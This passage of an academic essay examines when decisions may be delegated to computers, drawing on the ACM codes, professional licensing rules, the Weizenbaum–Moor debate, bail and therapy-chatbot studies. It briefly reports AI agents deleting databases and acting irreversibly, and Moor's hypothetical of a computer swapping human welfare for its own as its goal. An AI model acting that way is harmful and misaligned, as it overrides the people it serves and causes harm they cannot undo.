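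All three drafts lack two more sentences that matter for delegation. One is about redress, and the other is the advice in 2.9 that when misuse or harm is predictable or unavoidable, the best option may be not to implement the system.

The task force deliberately wrote "should" almost everywhere because principles can conflict, and a professional who "must" follow two conflicting principles will violate the Code whatever he does. It also refused to define "harm" and "public good" more exactly, because it did not want the Code to work like an algorithm. The final text does use "must" for two duties that concern developers of decision systems, reporting major risks and admitting a lack of expertise. The rest depends on judgement. The Code would have obliged the triage company to think about everyone affected and tell the hospital, but not to choose a particular threshold.

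### The ACM's statement of 2022

Four years later, the ACM's policy office published a statement specifically about decision systems. In *Statement on Principles for Responsible Algorithmic Systems*, Baeza-Yates and Matthews (2022), writing with many contributors, begin by observing that machines already make many decisions in employment, credit, education, health care and criminal justice, often without substantive human review. They present their nine principles as consistent with the 2018 Code, but they ask for more than the Code does.

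The statement's opening principle sets conditions for building a system at all. Designers need explicit authorisation to build and deploy it, expertise in the field where people will use it, and a scientific basis for its intended use. The people it affects should also widely regard the designers as legitimate. The 2018 Code requires a programmer without expertise in disability assessment to disclose that, whereas the statement requires the design team to have the expertise. The demand for a scientific basis also rules out some products altogether, such as Baeza-Yates and Matthews's example of software that infers personality from pictures of faces. An employer could test such software for years and find that it agrees with the company's interviewers, without learning anything about the applicants' personalities.

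In a footnote at the end, Baeza-Yates and Matthews urge designers and developers to produce enough evidence of a system's reliability for people to use it responsibly, so that users need not simply trust it. Many companies leave this work to their customers. Baeza-Yates and Matthews give "trustworthy AI" as an example of the language they want to avoid. To use a program responsibly, a caseworker needs to know how often it is wrong and on which kinds of claim, and she can't learn that from the word "trustworthy".

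Other requirements are more practical:

- Builders and operators should hold a system to the standards that people have to meet when they make equivalent decisions.
- Developers should carry out extensive impact assessments before deployment.
- A system should show how confident it is in each output, and people should step in when confidence is low.
- Where a system is critical to life and well-being, someone independent should verify it.
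- Developers should help outsiders to test their systems, for instance by removing contract terms that discourage people from publishing the results.
- Trade secrets do not excuse a developer from admitting and repairing errors.

According to Baeza-Yates and Matthews, the most accurate setting is rarely the best one, as in the triage example. They add that in criminal justice a false alarm can be the worse mistake, because it may put an innocent person in prison.

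None of this relieves the deployer of responsibility. Operators remain responsible for their decisions whether or not they use an algorithm, and public and private bodies should answer for the algorithms they use even when nobody can explain in detail how they produced a result. They are responsible for the whole system in its setting, including the parts they bought. When a problem appears, the deploying organisation should document how it will fix it and when it would suspend the system or stop using it. So the agency could not tell the woman that the software company was to blame for the refusal. The company could not escape responsibility by publishing a long list of known faults either, since Baeza-Yates and Matthews add that nobody should use transparency to transfer responsibility to others.

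The opening principle is hard to apply to general-purpose models. No company has expertise in medicine, welfare, hiring and law, and a model that people can use for anything has no single intended use to find a scientific basis for. Reading the principle as a ban on such models seems too strong, since most of what people do with them is not high-stakes. It makes more sense to apply it to whoever turns the model into a product that decides something. The company that built the benefit program on a language model would need the expertise and the scientific basis. So would the model's maker if it sold the model directly to agencies for assessing claims.

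The statement has less authority than the Code. Its principles are meant to start discussions and research, and it leaves liability to the law. It is also vague about who gives the "explicit authorization". If a manager's signature is enough, the requirement adds little, but it would be much stronger if a public body had to decide.

### Systems that act for themselves

An AI agent carries out a task over many steps and uses other software to do it, whereas older systems produced one score or recommendation at a time. Citing the medical records company Epic, AIhub's *Top AI ethics and policy issues of 2025* (2026) describes an AI system in health care that can initiate actions independently of clinicians. It forecasts that ethical evaluation will shift from what systems predict to what they do. In 2025, the ACM's US policy committee called for clear responsibility, strong monitoring and transparent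 governance for AI agents.

Its European counterpart published a policy brief in October 2025 that defines agents as systems that can set or refine plans and carry out tasks "with minimal or no human oversight", according to ACM's *Influential Policy Group Proposes Fundamental Rethinking of AI Regulation in Europe* (2025). The committee thinks checks before release are not enough for a system that keeps running and adapting, so it also wants controls during operation. This is the same idea as the reassessment rule in 2.5, except that the committee wants legislators to act on it by adding to the EU's AI Act. None of the main recommendations in the announcement gives a duty to the individual developer.

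By 2026 the worry had moved from future systems to ones already in use. *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) describes agents that delete databases, advise patients and generate legal documents, though law and regulation are not ready for them. It points out that people cannot simply take back a wrong output once an agent has acted on it. This weakens the Code's remedy of undoing harm. That remedy makes sense when the agency can pay a wrongly refused claimant what it owes her. It makes less sense for a patient who has already followed bad advice, so the developer has to do more to prevent such harm before release.

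Agents have also changed how developers work. AIhub discusses "vibe coding", in which a developer repeatedly instructs a language model to write and debug a program, leaving many design decisions to the model. Suppose the benefit program's treatment of old wage records came about this way, so that nobody at the company chose it and perhaps nobody read the relevant lines. The Code still requires the company to disclose the limitation, which it can do only by examining the program as carefully as if a stranger had written it.

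### Other computing codes

Software engineers have their own code, the *Software Engineering Code of Ethics and Professional Practice*. ACM and the Computer Society of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE-CS) approved it in 1999 as the standard for teaching and practising software engineering. It has a short version that states the aspirations and a full version with detailed clauses, because the drafters thought that aspirations alone become empty and details alone become legalistic.

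The detailed clauses use "shall", and some are stricter than anything in the ACM Code. Wright quotes clause 6.07, which requires engineers to avoid false claims about their software and claims that people might reasonably consider speculative, vacuous or misleading, and clause 6.08, which requires them to take responsibility for detecting, correcting and reporting errors. Clause 1.03 lets an engineer approve software only if she has a well-founded belief that it is safe, meets its specifications and has passed appropriate tests. This clause suits delegation well because it attaches the duty to a specific person's act. Somebody approved the benefit program for release, and one can ask her what she believed about stale records and why.

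The IEEE's own code of ethics is much shorter. IEEE members promise to put the public's safety, health and welfare first, to disclose promptly anything that might endanger the public, and to accept technical work only if they are qualified or have fully disclosed their limitations. Members of BCS, the British professional body for computing, likewise promise to work within their competence, and they accept responsibility for their own work and that of people they supervise. The codes agree closely on competence and honesty, but the IEEE and BCS codes have no counterpart to the ACM's rule that people must keep reassessing an unpredictable system or not deploy it.

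### Where professionals need a licence

Doctors, lawyers and many engineers need a licence to practise, and their professional bodies have approached AI by regulating the person who uses the system rather than its developers.

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, allows lawyers to use generative AI, but they must have a reasonable understanding of the tool's abilities and limits, check its output as thoroughly as the task requires, and not leave their professional judgement to it. The Federation of State Medical Boards said in the same year that doctors who use AI remain responsible for the care they give and should be able to explain why they followed or rejected its advice. In engineering, the idea is older than AI. The code of the National Society of Professional Engineers forbids engineers to sign plans unless they are competent in the subject and the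 plans were prepared under their direction and control. The society's ethics board has applied this rule to AI tools, allowing engineers to draft with them as long as they stay in charge of the design.

These rules have an advantage over the computing codes because they make it clear who is responsible. If a brief cites a case that does not exist, the court and the bar know which lawyer signed it. She could also have checked, since reading a case takes minutes. A doctor with an opaque risk score is in a harder position, for the reasons Smith, Birchley and Ives gave in arguing that developers share responsibility with clinicians. Requiring her to use her own judgement does not give her a way to assess the score.

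A lawyer can acquire a reasonable understanding of a tool's limits only if its maker discloses them, as Principle 1.3 of the ACM Code requires, but the bar can discipline only the lawyer, not the maker.

Many high-stakes decisions involve no licensed person. A caseworker who approves a system's refusal has no licence to lose, and recruiters and loan officers usually don't either. A rule for licensed users protects nobody in those fields, so the codes for developers matter more.

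### What the ACM can do to a member

Under the 1992 Code, the only penalty for violating a principle was expulsion from the ACM. The 2018 Code introduced degrees of violation, with milder remedies, because its drafters thought the single penalty too crude. The penalties still apply only to ACM members and events, as Communications of the ACM explains, although the principles are meant for the whole profession.

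A programmer expelled from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) loses much less than a doctor whose medical board revokes her licence. The law does not require programmers to belong to the ACM, so an expelled member can keep working on the same program. The ACM also cannot expel the member's employer, because its Code does not apply to companies as such.

The task force would probably reply that punishment was never the main purpose. It wanted the Code to inspire and educate, and to tell the public what to expect from the profession. A code can also help employees who want to refuse a task, since they can cite a published standard rather than only their own scruples. These are reasonable hopes, but they all assume that developers who know the Code decide differently from those who don't.

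### Does reading the Code change decisions?

In 2018, while the ACM was finishing its revision, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill of North Carolina State University tested that assumption in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* They recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. Most of the professionals were over 40. Each participant imagined having just joined a company as lead developer. About half read that the company was built on strong ethical standards. The others read that it was built on the ACM Code, saw a short version of the code and could open the full text.

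Everyone then responded to 11 short scenarios by choosing one of two actions or answering that they were unsure. The researchers took the scenarios from developers' questions on an online forum, an earlier study of business students and two scandals. In one, Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to cut their emissions when they detected an official test. In the other, an engineer took self-driving car code home from Waymo before joining a competitor.

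The Code made no statistically significant difference in any scenario, for students or for professionals. The table shows how many participants chose the questionable action in the two scenarios based on scandals.

| | Saw the Code | Did not see it |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals who would write the test-evading software | 21 of 49 (43%) | 21 of 56 (38%) |
| Students who would write it | 5 of 29 (17%) | 7 of 34 (21%) |
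| Professionals who would copy company data to a personal drive | 5 of 49 (10%) | 6 of 56 (11%) |
| Students who would copy it | 0 of 29 (0%) | 1 of 34 (3%) |

McNamara and colleagues wondered whether the students had skipped the Code, so they recorded who opened it or spent at least thirty seconds on the page describing the company. Excluding the two students who did neither did not change the results.

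The study is too small to show that the Code has no effect. With 49 professionals in one group and 56 in the other, it had a good chance of detecting a difference in any one scenario only if that difference was about 27 percentage points or more, and correcting for 11 scenarios makes the detectable difference larger still. A code that persuaded one developer in ten would be well worth having, but this experiment would probably have missed that effect. The comparison group had also just read that its new employer cared about ethics, so the experiment measured what the Code adds to a general reminder. Finally, participants reported what they would do, which may differ from what they do at work when a manager is waiting.

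Even so, the result suggests that publishing a code may not be enough. Two fifths of the professionals said they would write software to cheat an emissions test, and those who had just seen the Code were no less willing. Most had probably given the Code little thought before. Only 39 of the 105 knew of the ACM and knew it had a code, although 100 of the 105 thought ethical behaviour was important for success in an organisation.

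More encouragingly, none of the 19 students who recognised the Volkswagen story behind the scenario would write the software, while 12 of the other 44 would. McNamara and colleagues suggest that developers may learn more from well-known scandals than from principles. That is plausible, but the researchers did not control which students knew the story, and those who follow the news may have been more cautious to begin with.

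Research in other fields is mixed. McNamara and colleagues list six studies that found fewer unethical decisions where a code was present and two that found no significant effect. They also describe Harrington's 1996 finding that codes did little to stop information systems employees from misusing computers, and that a person's tendency to deny responsibility mattered more. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) is more pessimistic, and cites several studies to support the view that guidelines alone do not affect professionals' decisions. However, its evidence on the ACM Code comes from the 2018 experiment, so the paper should not count as a second test of that code.

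Developers may also know what the Code requires but lack the power to do it. *Ethics in the Software Development Process* (2020) treats the most basic choice, whether to develop a tool at all, as a matter of business ethics and not one for the development team. A programmer can follow 2.6 and decline to work on the benefit program, but the company will usually give the work to someone else.

A more recent survey, *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025), found signs of the same pressure. Of the 22 respondents who put release deadlines first, 14 reported that this interfered with ethical considerations, as did 14 of the 25 who put investors' expectations first. Both groups reported significantly more interference than respondents who put quality first. The groups are small and the answers were self-reported, so the proportions could easily be off. Only about a third of respondents said they were always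 clear about how their code affected end users. The others would sometimes have trouble giving the thorough evaluation that 2.5 demands, even if they knew the Code well.

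## Whether some decisions should stay with people however good the machine

The ACM Code does not reserve any decision for people. In 1976 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in *Computer Power and Human Reason* that people should keep some decisions for themselves however intelligent computers become. Ten years earlier he had written ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist, often by turning what the user typed into a question. He was disturbed that people confided in it, and even more shocked when Kenneth Colby, a psychiatrist, proposed that such programs could take over part of a therapist's work. Weizenbaum had assumed that nobody could help a person with emotional problems without understanding that person through empathy.

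### Weizenbaum's argument

Weizenbaum's main examples were the judge and the psychiatrist. Set out in premises, his argument is roughly this:

1. People come to understand certain human affairs by growing up and living as human beings.
2. A computer must get its knowledge of the world in some other way.
3. Its intelligence will therefore always be alien to those affairs, however great it becomes.
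4. When an alien intelligence decides such a matter, even correctly, it does so on a basis that people should not accept.
5. People should not hand a decision to something that decides on a basis they should not accept.

It follows that people should not hand these decisions to computers. The first three premises come from Weizenbaum (1976), in *A Response to John McCarthy*, where he also says he sees no limit to how intelligent a computer could become. The others come from a passage of his book that Moor quotes. There Weizenbaum allows that computers may sometimes make "correct" judicial and psychiatric decisions, "but always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept". Showing that a computer makes fewer mistakes than a judge does not refute this argument. *Judging Computation* quotes Weizenbaum as saying that the relevant issues are ethical, not technological or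 mathematical.

The fourth premise needs the most support. A blood test has nothing to do with human experience, and patients are right to accept its results. Weizenbaum limits his claim to "a certain range of human affairs", so he needs to explain why a prison sentence falls inside that range and a diagnosis of anaemia falls outside it. Perhaps the difference is that a sentence expresses blame, which is something people do to each other, while a diagnosis only reports a fact. Later writers developed this idea, but Weizenbaum's first critics mostly attacked other premises.

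### The reviewers at Stanford

Three Stanford scientists reviewed the book, and all had a stake in the matter. John McCarthy had coined the term "artificial intelligence". Bruce Buchanan and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg had worked on DENDRAL, a program that identified the structure of molecules.

McCarthy (1976), in *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*, denied that a different experience of the world must produce an alien intelligence. He argued that people who can neither see nor hear can still develop a view of the world surprisingly similar to everyone else's. This is good evidence that human understanding doesn't require all the usual senses, but weaker evidence that it doesn't require a human life, because a deaf-blind child still gets hungry, has parents and fears losing them. Today's language models are a harder case for Weizenbaum, since they learn from an enormous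 amount of what people have written about grief, guilt and fear.

Whether writing is enough depends on how much of human experience people can put into words. This matters in the version of the argument that Buchanan (1976) attributes to Weizenbaum in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*. On Buchanan's reading, Weizenbaum holds that it is wrong to let anyone treat people as less than "whole persons", and that computers can never fully understand human problems because they must ignore whatever language cannot describe. He concludes that it is wrong to make computers deal with human affairs.

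Buchanan thought the rule about whole persons was hard to apply, because people sometimes want others to treat them as anonymous, as in voting. A woman who claims disability benefit may likewise be glad that the program reading her wage record knows nothing about her divorce. Buchanan also noticed that the argument, pushed far enough, would imply that even the worst human decision-maker is better qualified than the best program. He found it more credible that programs are dangerous in the hands of poor managers. A competent manager understands the basis for a program's decisions and is willing to override them. Competent management is a remedy for bad decisions, but it will not satisfy a defendant who thinks the state owes him a human judge.

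Another of Buchanan's criticisms applies to developers who rely on their consciences. Weizenbaum said he was asking others only to have the courage to refuse when an inner voice told them an act was wrong, not to adopt his criteria. Buchanan answered that we don't know what another person's conscience tells him, so knowing that he has consulted it doesn't necessarily make us feel safer. He wanted scientists to give reasons for stopping research as well as for continuing it. A developer who refuses to automate sentencing should be able to explain why sentencing is different from reading a blood test.

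Lederberg, in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, conceded more than the others. He was persuaded that compassion and judgement need the lifelong experience of having been human, and he thought it unlikely and undesirable that machines would get that experience. But he added that we should hold the people we trust for ethical leadership to the same standard. This complicates the case for reserving sentencing for human judges, because a judge may know very little about the lives of the people he sentences.

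### Whether a cure can cost too much

Weizenbaum and McCarthy argued most directly over the example of psychotherapy. McCarthy could not see what was wrong with therapy by computer if it cured people. Weizenbaum replied that prefrontal lobotomy, an operation on the front of the brain, also "cures" certain mental disorders, and asked at what price. He feared that a patient who received therapy from a computer would come to see himself as a mere object. He believed this image of what it means to be human would be "prohibitively costly to human culture".

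Weizenbaum used the example of surgeons to explain how such an image might spread. Surgeons have to keep some psychological distance from the patient while cutting, but he claimed that after years of this, many see everyone, including themselves, as objects. *The Limits of Computation* connects this fear to a broader claim in his book that computers had strengthened existing pressures towards a mechanistic image of humanity.

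McCarthy answered that lobotomy does not cure people if it destroys part of their personality. So the two men partly disagreed about what counts as a cure. If a real cure must leave a patient's sense of himself intact, researchers can investigate whether patients treated by a computer lose that sense. McCarthy thought work on a computer psychotherapist was premature, and he had no existing program to defend. But he asked whether it would be immoral even to try to make one, if its makers took the usual medical precautions to test whether it worked and what side effects it had.

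In the draft of his review, McCarthy (1976) had also complained that Weizenbaum's hostility to analysing living things as interacting parts would, taken literally, rule out medicine and experimental biology. Weizenbaum replied that he objected to treating science, or any other system of thought, as the only legitimate way of seeing the world. On that view, a doctor may regard depression as a disturbance of the brain, as long as she can also regard it as something happening to a person.

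Lederberg doubted that a mechanistic view of people leads to cruelty. He said the people behind the most savage tyrannies he could find in history, including Nazism, believed in a special life force and thought their own side had more of it. He may be right about tyrannies, but machine therapy would still be objectionable if patients came to think of their sadness as a malfunction and stopped expecting anyone to understand it.

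### Moor's reply

Three years later, Moor argued that Weizenbaum had confused lack of information with lack of competence. Weizenbaum had compared computers to people who have to make decisions in a foreign culture. Moor agreed that there may be good reasons not to let outsiders make some decisions, but he saw no reason in principle why an informed outsider could not be competent. For example, a visiting physician may make better medical decisions than anyone in the community she visits, and a computer may be very good at deciding how to treat a bacterial infection even though it never has one.

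Moor also asks what Weizenbaum means by the "basis" of a decision. If Weizenbaum means the computer's internal operation, he hasn't shown why people must reject it. If he means the reasons a computer could give, these might be excellent. Moor imagines a computer that justifies its judicial decisions with detailed precedents and a superb theory of justice. He accepts that such a computer may never exist, but Weizenbaum's claim that computers "always and necessarily" decide on a basis people should reject is true only if such a computer is impossible.

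This is a convincing reply to the claim that computers must be bad at judging people, but less so to the objection that a computer has no standing to judge them. A law professor in the public gallery may know more law than the judge and give better reasons, but she can't sentence the defendant. Moor's own distinction between the ability to make decisions and the power to make them allows for this. Anyone defending Weizenbaum would have to argue that some kinds of power should belong only to people, even when something else has more ability.

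### Three maxims with exceptions

Moor next considers three general rules for keeping decisions away from computers. He calls them "dubious maxims" because each is plausible but has exceptions.

- **Computers should never make decisions that people want to make.** People enjoy making many of their own decisions, and a computer that told someone which shoe to put on first would make his life worse. But people might also want to make medical decisions that a computer could make far better. If letting it decide would save many lives, Moor thinks there is a powerful moral argument for doing so.
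- **Computers should never make decisions that people can make more competently.** Some factory work and long space flights are so boring or dangerous that it would be better to spare people from them, even if the computer decided somewhat less well.
- **Computers should never make decisions that people cannot override.** Moor imagines that automated cars greatly reduce deaths and injuries, but that the accident rate soars whenever people override them. He thinks it would then be better to make overriding impossible.

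Driverless taxis have since made part of the car example real. In 2025, researchers at Waymo, which runs such taxis in several American cities, compared 56.7 million miles of the taxis' driving with human benchmarks and reported 85% fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injuries. The comparison is the company's own and covers only the places where the taxis operate. It also doesn't test Moor's other assumption, that accidents would rise if passengers could take over, though that seems likely when a passenger hasn't been watching the road.

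People can still oversee the cars when passengers cannot steer them. Kuflik's distinction applies here, since the company and regulators can review the whole fleet and take it off the road even if nobody can overrule a car at a junction. But the developer takes on more responsibility by removing the controls, because the passenger can no longer correct its mistakes.

Moor's exceptions show that none of the maxims holds in every case. A developer could still treat them as presumptions, and ask for strong evidence before building a product that breaks one. Each exception describes a case where breaking the maxim has better consequences, and Moor says he wants people to regard computer decision-making as a means to their goals. But someone who thinks a defendant has a right to a human judge will not give up that view just because a computer would produce better results on average.

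### The decision Moor would never delegate

Moor makes one exception to his case-by-case approach. He thinks computers should never decide what people's basic goals and values should be, or how to rank them. He means ultimate values, such as human life and happiness, less suffering, and the search for truth. People use these values to judge other decisions and have no further values for judging the values themselves. If a computer replaced human welfare with computer welfare as the goal, for example, its later decisions might serve the new goal perfectly and be terrible for people.

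Moor did not think this prohibition would restrict computers much, because people rarely change their basic values. Deborah Johnson, a philosopher who has written on computer ethics since the 1980s, objected in 2025 that values are already built into the decisions computers make. In the triage program, for example, threshold B prioritizes avoiding false alarms over finding more of the ill patients, and the program applies that priority to everyone.

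Moor could reply that a person chose the threshold, so the computer didn't decide the priority. This is a good answer if the person knew what he was choosing, but a poor one if the program learned its priorities from data. Suppose an employer trains a hiring program on its managers' past choices, and those managers preferred applicants who could stay late. The program will learn to rank availability above experience, and parents of small children will do badly, although nobody at the employer or the developer decided that availability mattered more. Or suppose a benefits agency uses a language model to judge whether claimants had a "good reason" for missing an appointment. If the agency's rules don't define a good reason, the model's output will depend on some way of weighing a sick child against a cancelled bus.

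Johnson's objection therefore makes Moor's prohibition much broader than he expected. Taken strictly, it would rule out almost every high-stakes system, including his own example of automated cars, which have to trade speed against safety. The prohibition makes more sense as a duty for developers to look for the value judgements in their products, including those a system has learned, and take them to someone with the authority to settle them. The hospital can then choose the threshold, and the agency can define what counts as a good reason. Developers will not find every such judgement, especially in a general-purpose model, but they can find the ones that affect many people by testing the system on pairs of cases that differ in one respect.

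### When a person is owed a human decision

Even if a hospital settled all the values in advance, a patient might still object to having a machine apply them to her. Several later writers have tried to explain why. John Tasioulas, a legal philosopher at Oxford, argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics* (2022) that how a court reaches a sentence matters as well as the sentence itself. A human judge can take responsibility for the sentence. There is also some reciprocity between her and the defendant, because she lives under the same law and could imagine being in his place, whereas a machine has nothing at stake in how courts treat people.

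Philosophers often call what the defendant wants *recognition*. To recognise someone in this sense is to treat her as a person whose own account of herself deserves a hearing and might change one's mind. Failing to do so insults her dignity, even if the decision is correct. Reuben Binns's *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops* (2022) discusses a related idea, *individual justice*, which requires a decision-maker to assess each case on its own merits. A program that predicts from past cases may judge a claimant only by her resemblance to other people. Human officials generalise too, but they can notice when a claimant's circumstances are unlike any the rules were written to cover.

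The same issue arises in medicine, but only for some decisions. If a program reads a scan more accurately than a radiologist, the patient probably loses nothing by having the program read it. Deciding whether to stop treatment for a dying patient is different, because it depends on what she hopes for and what she can bear. She may reasonably want to make that decision with someone who understands that he will die too.

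Human decisions may often be worse than a machine's, which makes these arguments harder to accept. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues studied bail decisions in New York City, where judges choose which defendants must wait in jail for their trials. They trained an algorithm to predict who would fail to appear in court, and then simulated the results of letting it decide. The algorithm could have jailed up to 41.9% fewer defendants than the judges did, without any increase in missed court dates.

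This result comes from a simulation, and Kleinberg and colleagues had to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. Judges may also have cared about things other than court dates. But if the estimate is even half right, about 200 of every 1,000 jailed defendants are in jail because a human made the decision. Someone who insists on human judges would have to justify this to them as respect for their dignity. Few of them would accept that, especially if the decision followed a hearing of a few minutes.

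Defenders of human judgement can reply that bail is an unusually bad case for them. A bail decision depends largely on a prediction, and a defendant awaiting trial has not been found guilty. Sentencing also involves deciding how much blame someone deserves, which no later event can confirm. Their argument is strongest for decisions of that kind. It is weak for a benefit claim that depends only on whether a wage record is current, and somewhat stronger for one that depends on whether the claimant has been honest.

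The drawbacks of reserving a decision for people also depend on whether the affected person may decline a human decision. If the state owes a defendant a human judge for his own sake, he should be free to choose the algorithm instead. This would support offering people a choice, which developers could build into their products. The choice would have to be real, though, and a claimant whose rent is due on Friday has little choice between an answer from the program today and one from a caseworker in eight months. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the legal scholar Aziz Huq doubts that people should have a right to a human decision, and suggests a right to a well-calibrated machine decision instead.

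In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia asked Americans to rate the fairness of hypothetical legal proceedings. On average, participants thought human judges were fairer than AI judges. The gap shrank when the AI judge gave the parties a hearing and when its decisions were easier to interpret. It also seemed to come more from beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness than from doubts that a machine could understand the parties' point of view. These results are evidence against the idea that most people value a human judge for its own sake. But the participants were not defendants, and a person can be wronged without feeling it, so the experiments don't show whether courts owe anyone a human judge.

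### Judgements of value and tasks of one's own

In *What Machines Shouldn't Do*, the philosopher Scott Robbins argues that people should not delegate evaluative judgements to machines, such as whether a person is suspicious or a candidate is good. Someone can check a descriptive judgement, such as whether a bag contains a knife, by opening the bag, but nobody can check in the same way whether a traveller was "suspicious", so nobody can establish that the machine works. People also give up some control over what such words mean, because the pattern the machine uses gradually becomes the standard.

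Developers could use this distinction when they design a product. A program could report that an applicant has missed three loan payments and leave a loan officer to decide whether he is trustworthy. The applicant could then challenge the facts and the officer's judgement separately. Moor would probably reply that one can assess an evaluative decision by examining the reasons given for it, as one can ask a professor to justify a grade. That works only if the stated reasons are the ones that produced the output.

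Robbins's line is also harder to apply than it seems. "Likely to die within thirty days" is a description, but "high-risk" is partly an evaluation, and a developer can turn one into the other by adding a threshold. Leaving evaluations to people can also make decisions inconsistent, since two loan officers may disagree about who is trustworthy, and whether an applicant gets a loan may depend on which of them is on duty. A machine would at least apply the same standard to everyone, though that would include any unfairness in the standard.

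Kuflik's argument that a better performer is no help with crosswords and gifts supports a narrower restriction. Voting is a more serious example. If a program voted in a citizen's place, she would no longer be taking part in governing her country, even if the program knew her opinions well enough to predict her vote perfectly, or picked a candidate who would serve her interests better than the one she would have chosen. Jury service is partly similar, because it gives ordinary citizens a share in the power to convict.

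Nobody else loses much if a person insists on solving her own crossword, but when a task affects other people, its value to the person doing it counts for less. A surgeon may find great meaning in operating, but that would be a bad reason to deny her patient a more accurate machine. Kuflik's argument also applies equally to other people doing the task, since the crossword would be just as spoiled if the solver's brother filled it in. It therefore cannot explain why a defendant should have a human judge rather than a machine, because the judge is also someone else deciding for him, whether he likes it or not.

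### Testing the case of therapy

Lederberg asked whether users of therapy programs were really confused about what they were talking to, or whether some found the conversation useful while knowing that they were at best talking to themselves. He also asked whether anyone could show by experiment that such programs helped. Nobody could answer either question in the 1970s. He was sceptical, but he pointed out that patients do much of the work in therapy and that a machine might help them in the way a book does.

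Michael Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth College have since tested a therapy chatbot, Therabot, in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025). Therabot is a language model that the team trained further on therapy conversations written for the purpose. The 210 adults in the trial had symptoms of depression or generalised anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. The team randomly assigned 106 of them to use Therabot for four weeks and 104 to a waiting list. Everyone answered questionnaires about their symptoms at the start, after four weeks and after eight. The table gives the average change in score, and a larger fall means greater improvement. Each condition has its own scale, so the rows are not comparable.

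| Condition | Therabot, 4 weeks | Waiting list, 4 weeks | Therabot, 8 weeks | Waiting list, 8 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | −6.13 | −2.63 | −7.93 | −4.22 |
| Generalised anxiety | −2.32 | −0.13 | −3.18 | −1.11 |
| Eating disorder risk | −9.83 | −1.66 | −10.23 | −3.70 |

On a depression scale from 0 to 27, Therabot users improved by about 3.5 points more than people on a waiting list after four weeks. That is a substantial difference for a treatment that participants used for about six hours in total. But people on a waiting list know they are getting no treatment, and a comparison with them can't show whether Therabot is as good as a human therapist, or better than six hours with a good self-help book. The team that built the chatbot also ran the trial. Its staff watched the conversations and stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times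 to correct inappropriate responses. So the trial tested a chatbot under human supervision, and a company might not provide that supervision for a million users.

The waiting list is still a fair comparison for many patients, because they are waiting for treatment. Nicholas Jacobson, the senior researcher on the trial, has said that the United States has about 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety alone for every available provider. If only humans may provide therapy, someone who cannot find or afford a therapist may get none. Moor had this kind of loss in mind when he wrote that dehumanisation can come from people making decisions that computers should make, as well as the reverse.

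The trial answers part of McCarthy's question about efficacy and side effects, at least for one program over eight weeks. It also gives some reason to doubt Weizenbaum's claim that a machine could not "cure" people in any reasonable sense, though he would want to know more than patients' symptom scores. Future trials could measure some of what worried him by asking patients, before and after treatment, whether they see themselves as people with reasons for their feelings or as mechanisms in need of repair.

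Participants in the trial rated their bond with Therabot about as highly as patients in other studies rate their bond with human therapists. A supporter of Therabot could take this as evidence that participants did not feel like objects. Weizenbaum might have seen it as what he feared, since they felt understood by something that, in his view, could not understand them.

A trial of this kind would be almost useless for detecting harm to the culture as a whole, because it compares people who used the chatbot with people on a waiting list. If therapy by machine changed how everybody thinks about being human, both groups would change and the comparison would show no difference. Researchers might look for such an effect over decades or between countries, but it would be very hard to separate from other changes. No trial could establish Weizenbaum's ethical premise that people should reject a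 basis for treatment even if the treatment works. He needs an argument for that, and his analogy with lobotomy provides one only if machine therapy also damages the patient.

In August 2025 the governor of Illinois signed the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which forbids anyone to offer therapy to the public through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for administrative tasks such as scheduling and, with the client's consent, for supporting tasks such as analysing session records. They may not let it make therapeutic decisions on its own or communicate with clients therapeutically, and they must review any treatment plan it produces. Each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000.

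The Act resembles Weizenbaum's position in one respect, since a chatbot that outperformed therapists in every trial would still be illegal as an independent therapist. But the state's stated aim is to protect people from unqualified providers, including unregulated AI systems, and good trials could eventually meet that concern about competence. In the meantime, the ban may have a perverse effect, because it exempts self-help material that does not claim to be therapy and will be difficult to apply to a general-purpose chatbot that nobody sells as a therapist. A lonely person in Illinois can still confide in such a chatbot, but a company that has tested a product for that purpose cannot legally offer it as therapy.

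## Showing that a system is competent before it decides

Even if there is no other objection to delegating a decision, the developer still has to show that the system makes it well. Moor thought that whenever a computer decides something, people should ask what it is supposed to be competent at and how anyone has demonstrated that competence. He imagined a company announcing that its computer had decided on a 20% layoff, when the computer had only worked out which 20% of the employees had the least seniority. Even if it did that perfectly, this would not show that it could competently decide whether the company needs fewer people.

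A language model that passes a medical licensing exam is competent at answering exam questions. It is easy to assume that it can also tell which patients may go home, but a hospital would still have to check. The ACM's policy office wants designers and developers to produce evidence that a system is competent at the decisions it will make. Moor assigned this duty to people in general, and worried that economic pressure would keep them from asking whether a system is competent.

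### Clear and fuzzy standards

According to Moor, the evidence people need depends on the kind of decision. When the standards are clear, as in betting on a horse, anyone can classify each decision as correct or incorrect. It hardly matters if a bettor who routinely picks winners can't say why, and good reasons do little to make up for repeated losses. Some decisions are harder to classify because the standards are fuzzy, and justifications matter more as the standards get fuzzier. For example, nobody can count how many of a professor's grades were correct, but a colleague can read his reasons for each one.

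Many high-stakes decisions combine questions that have clear answers with questions that don't. In a disability claim, whether the claimant's wage record is out of date has a clear answer, but whether her pain prevents her from working does not. Even when the standard is clear, the record of outcomes can be incomplete. A bank learns which borrowers repay, but never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

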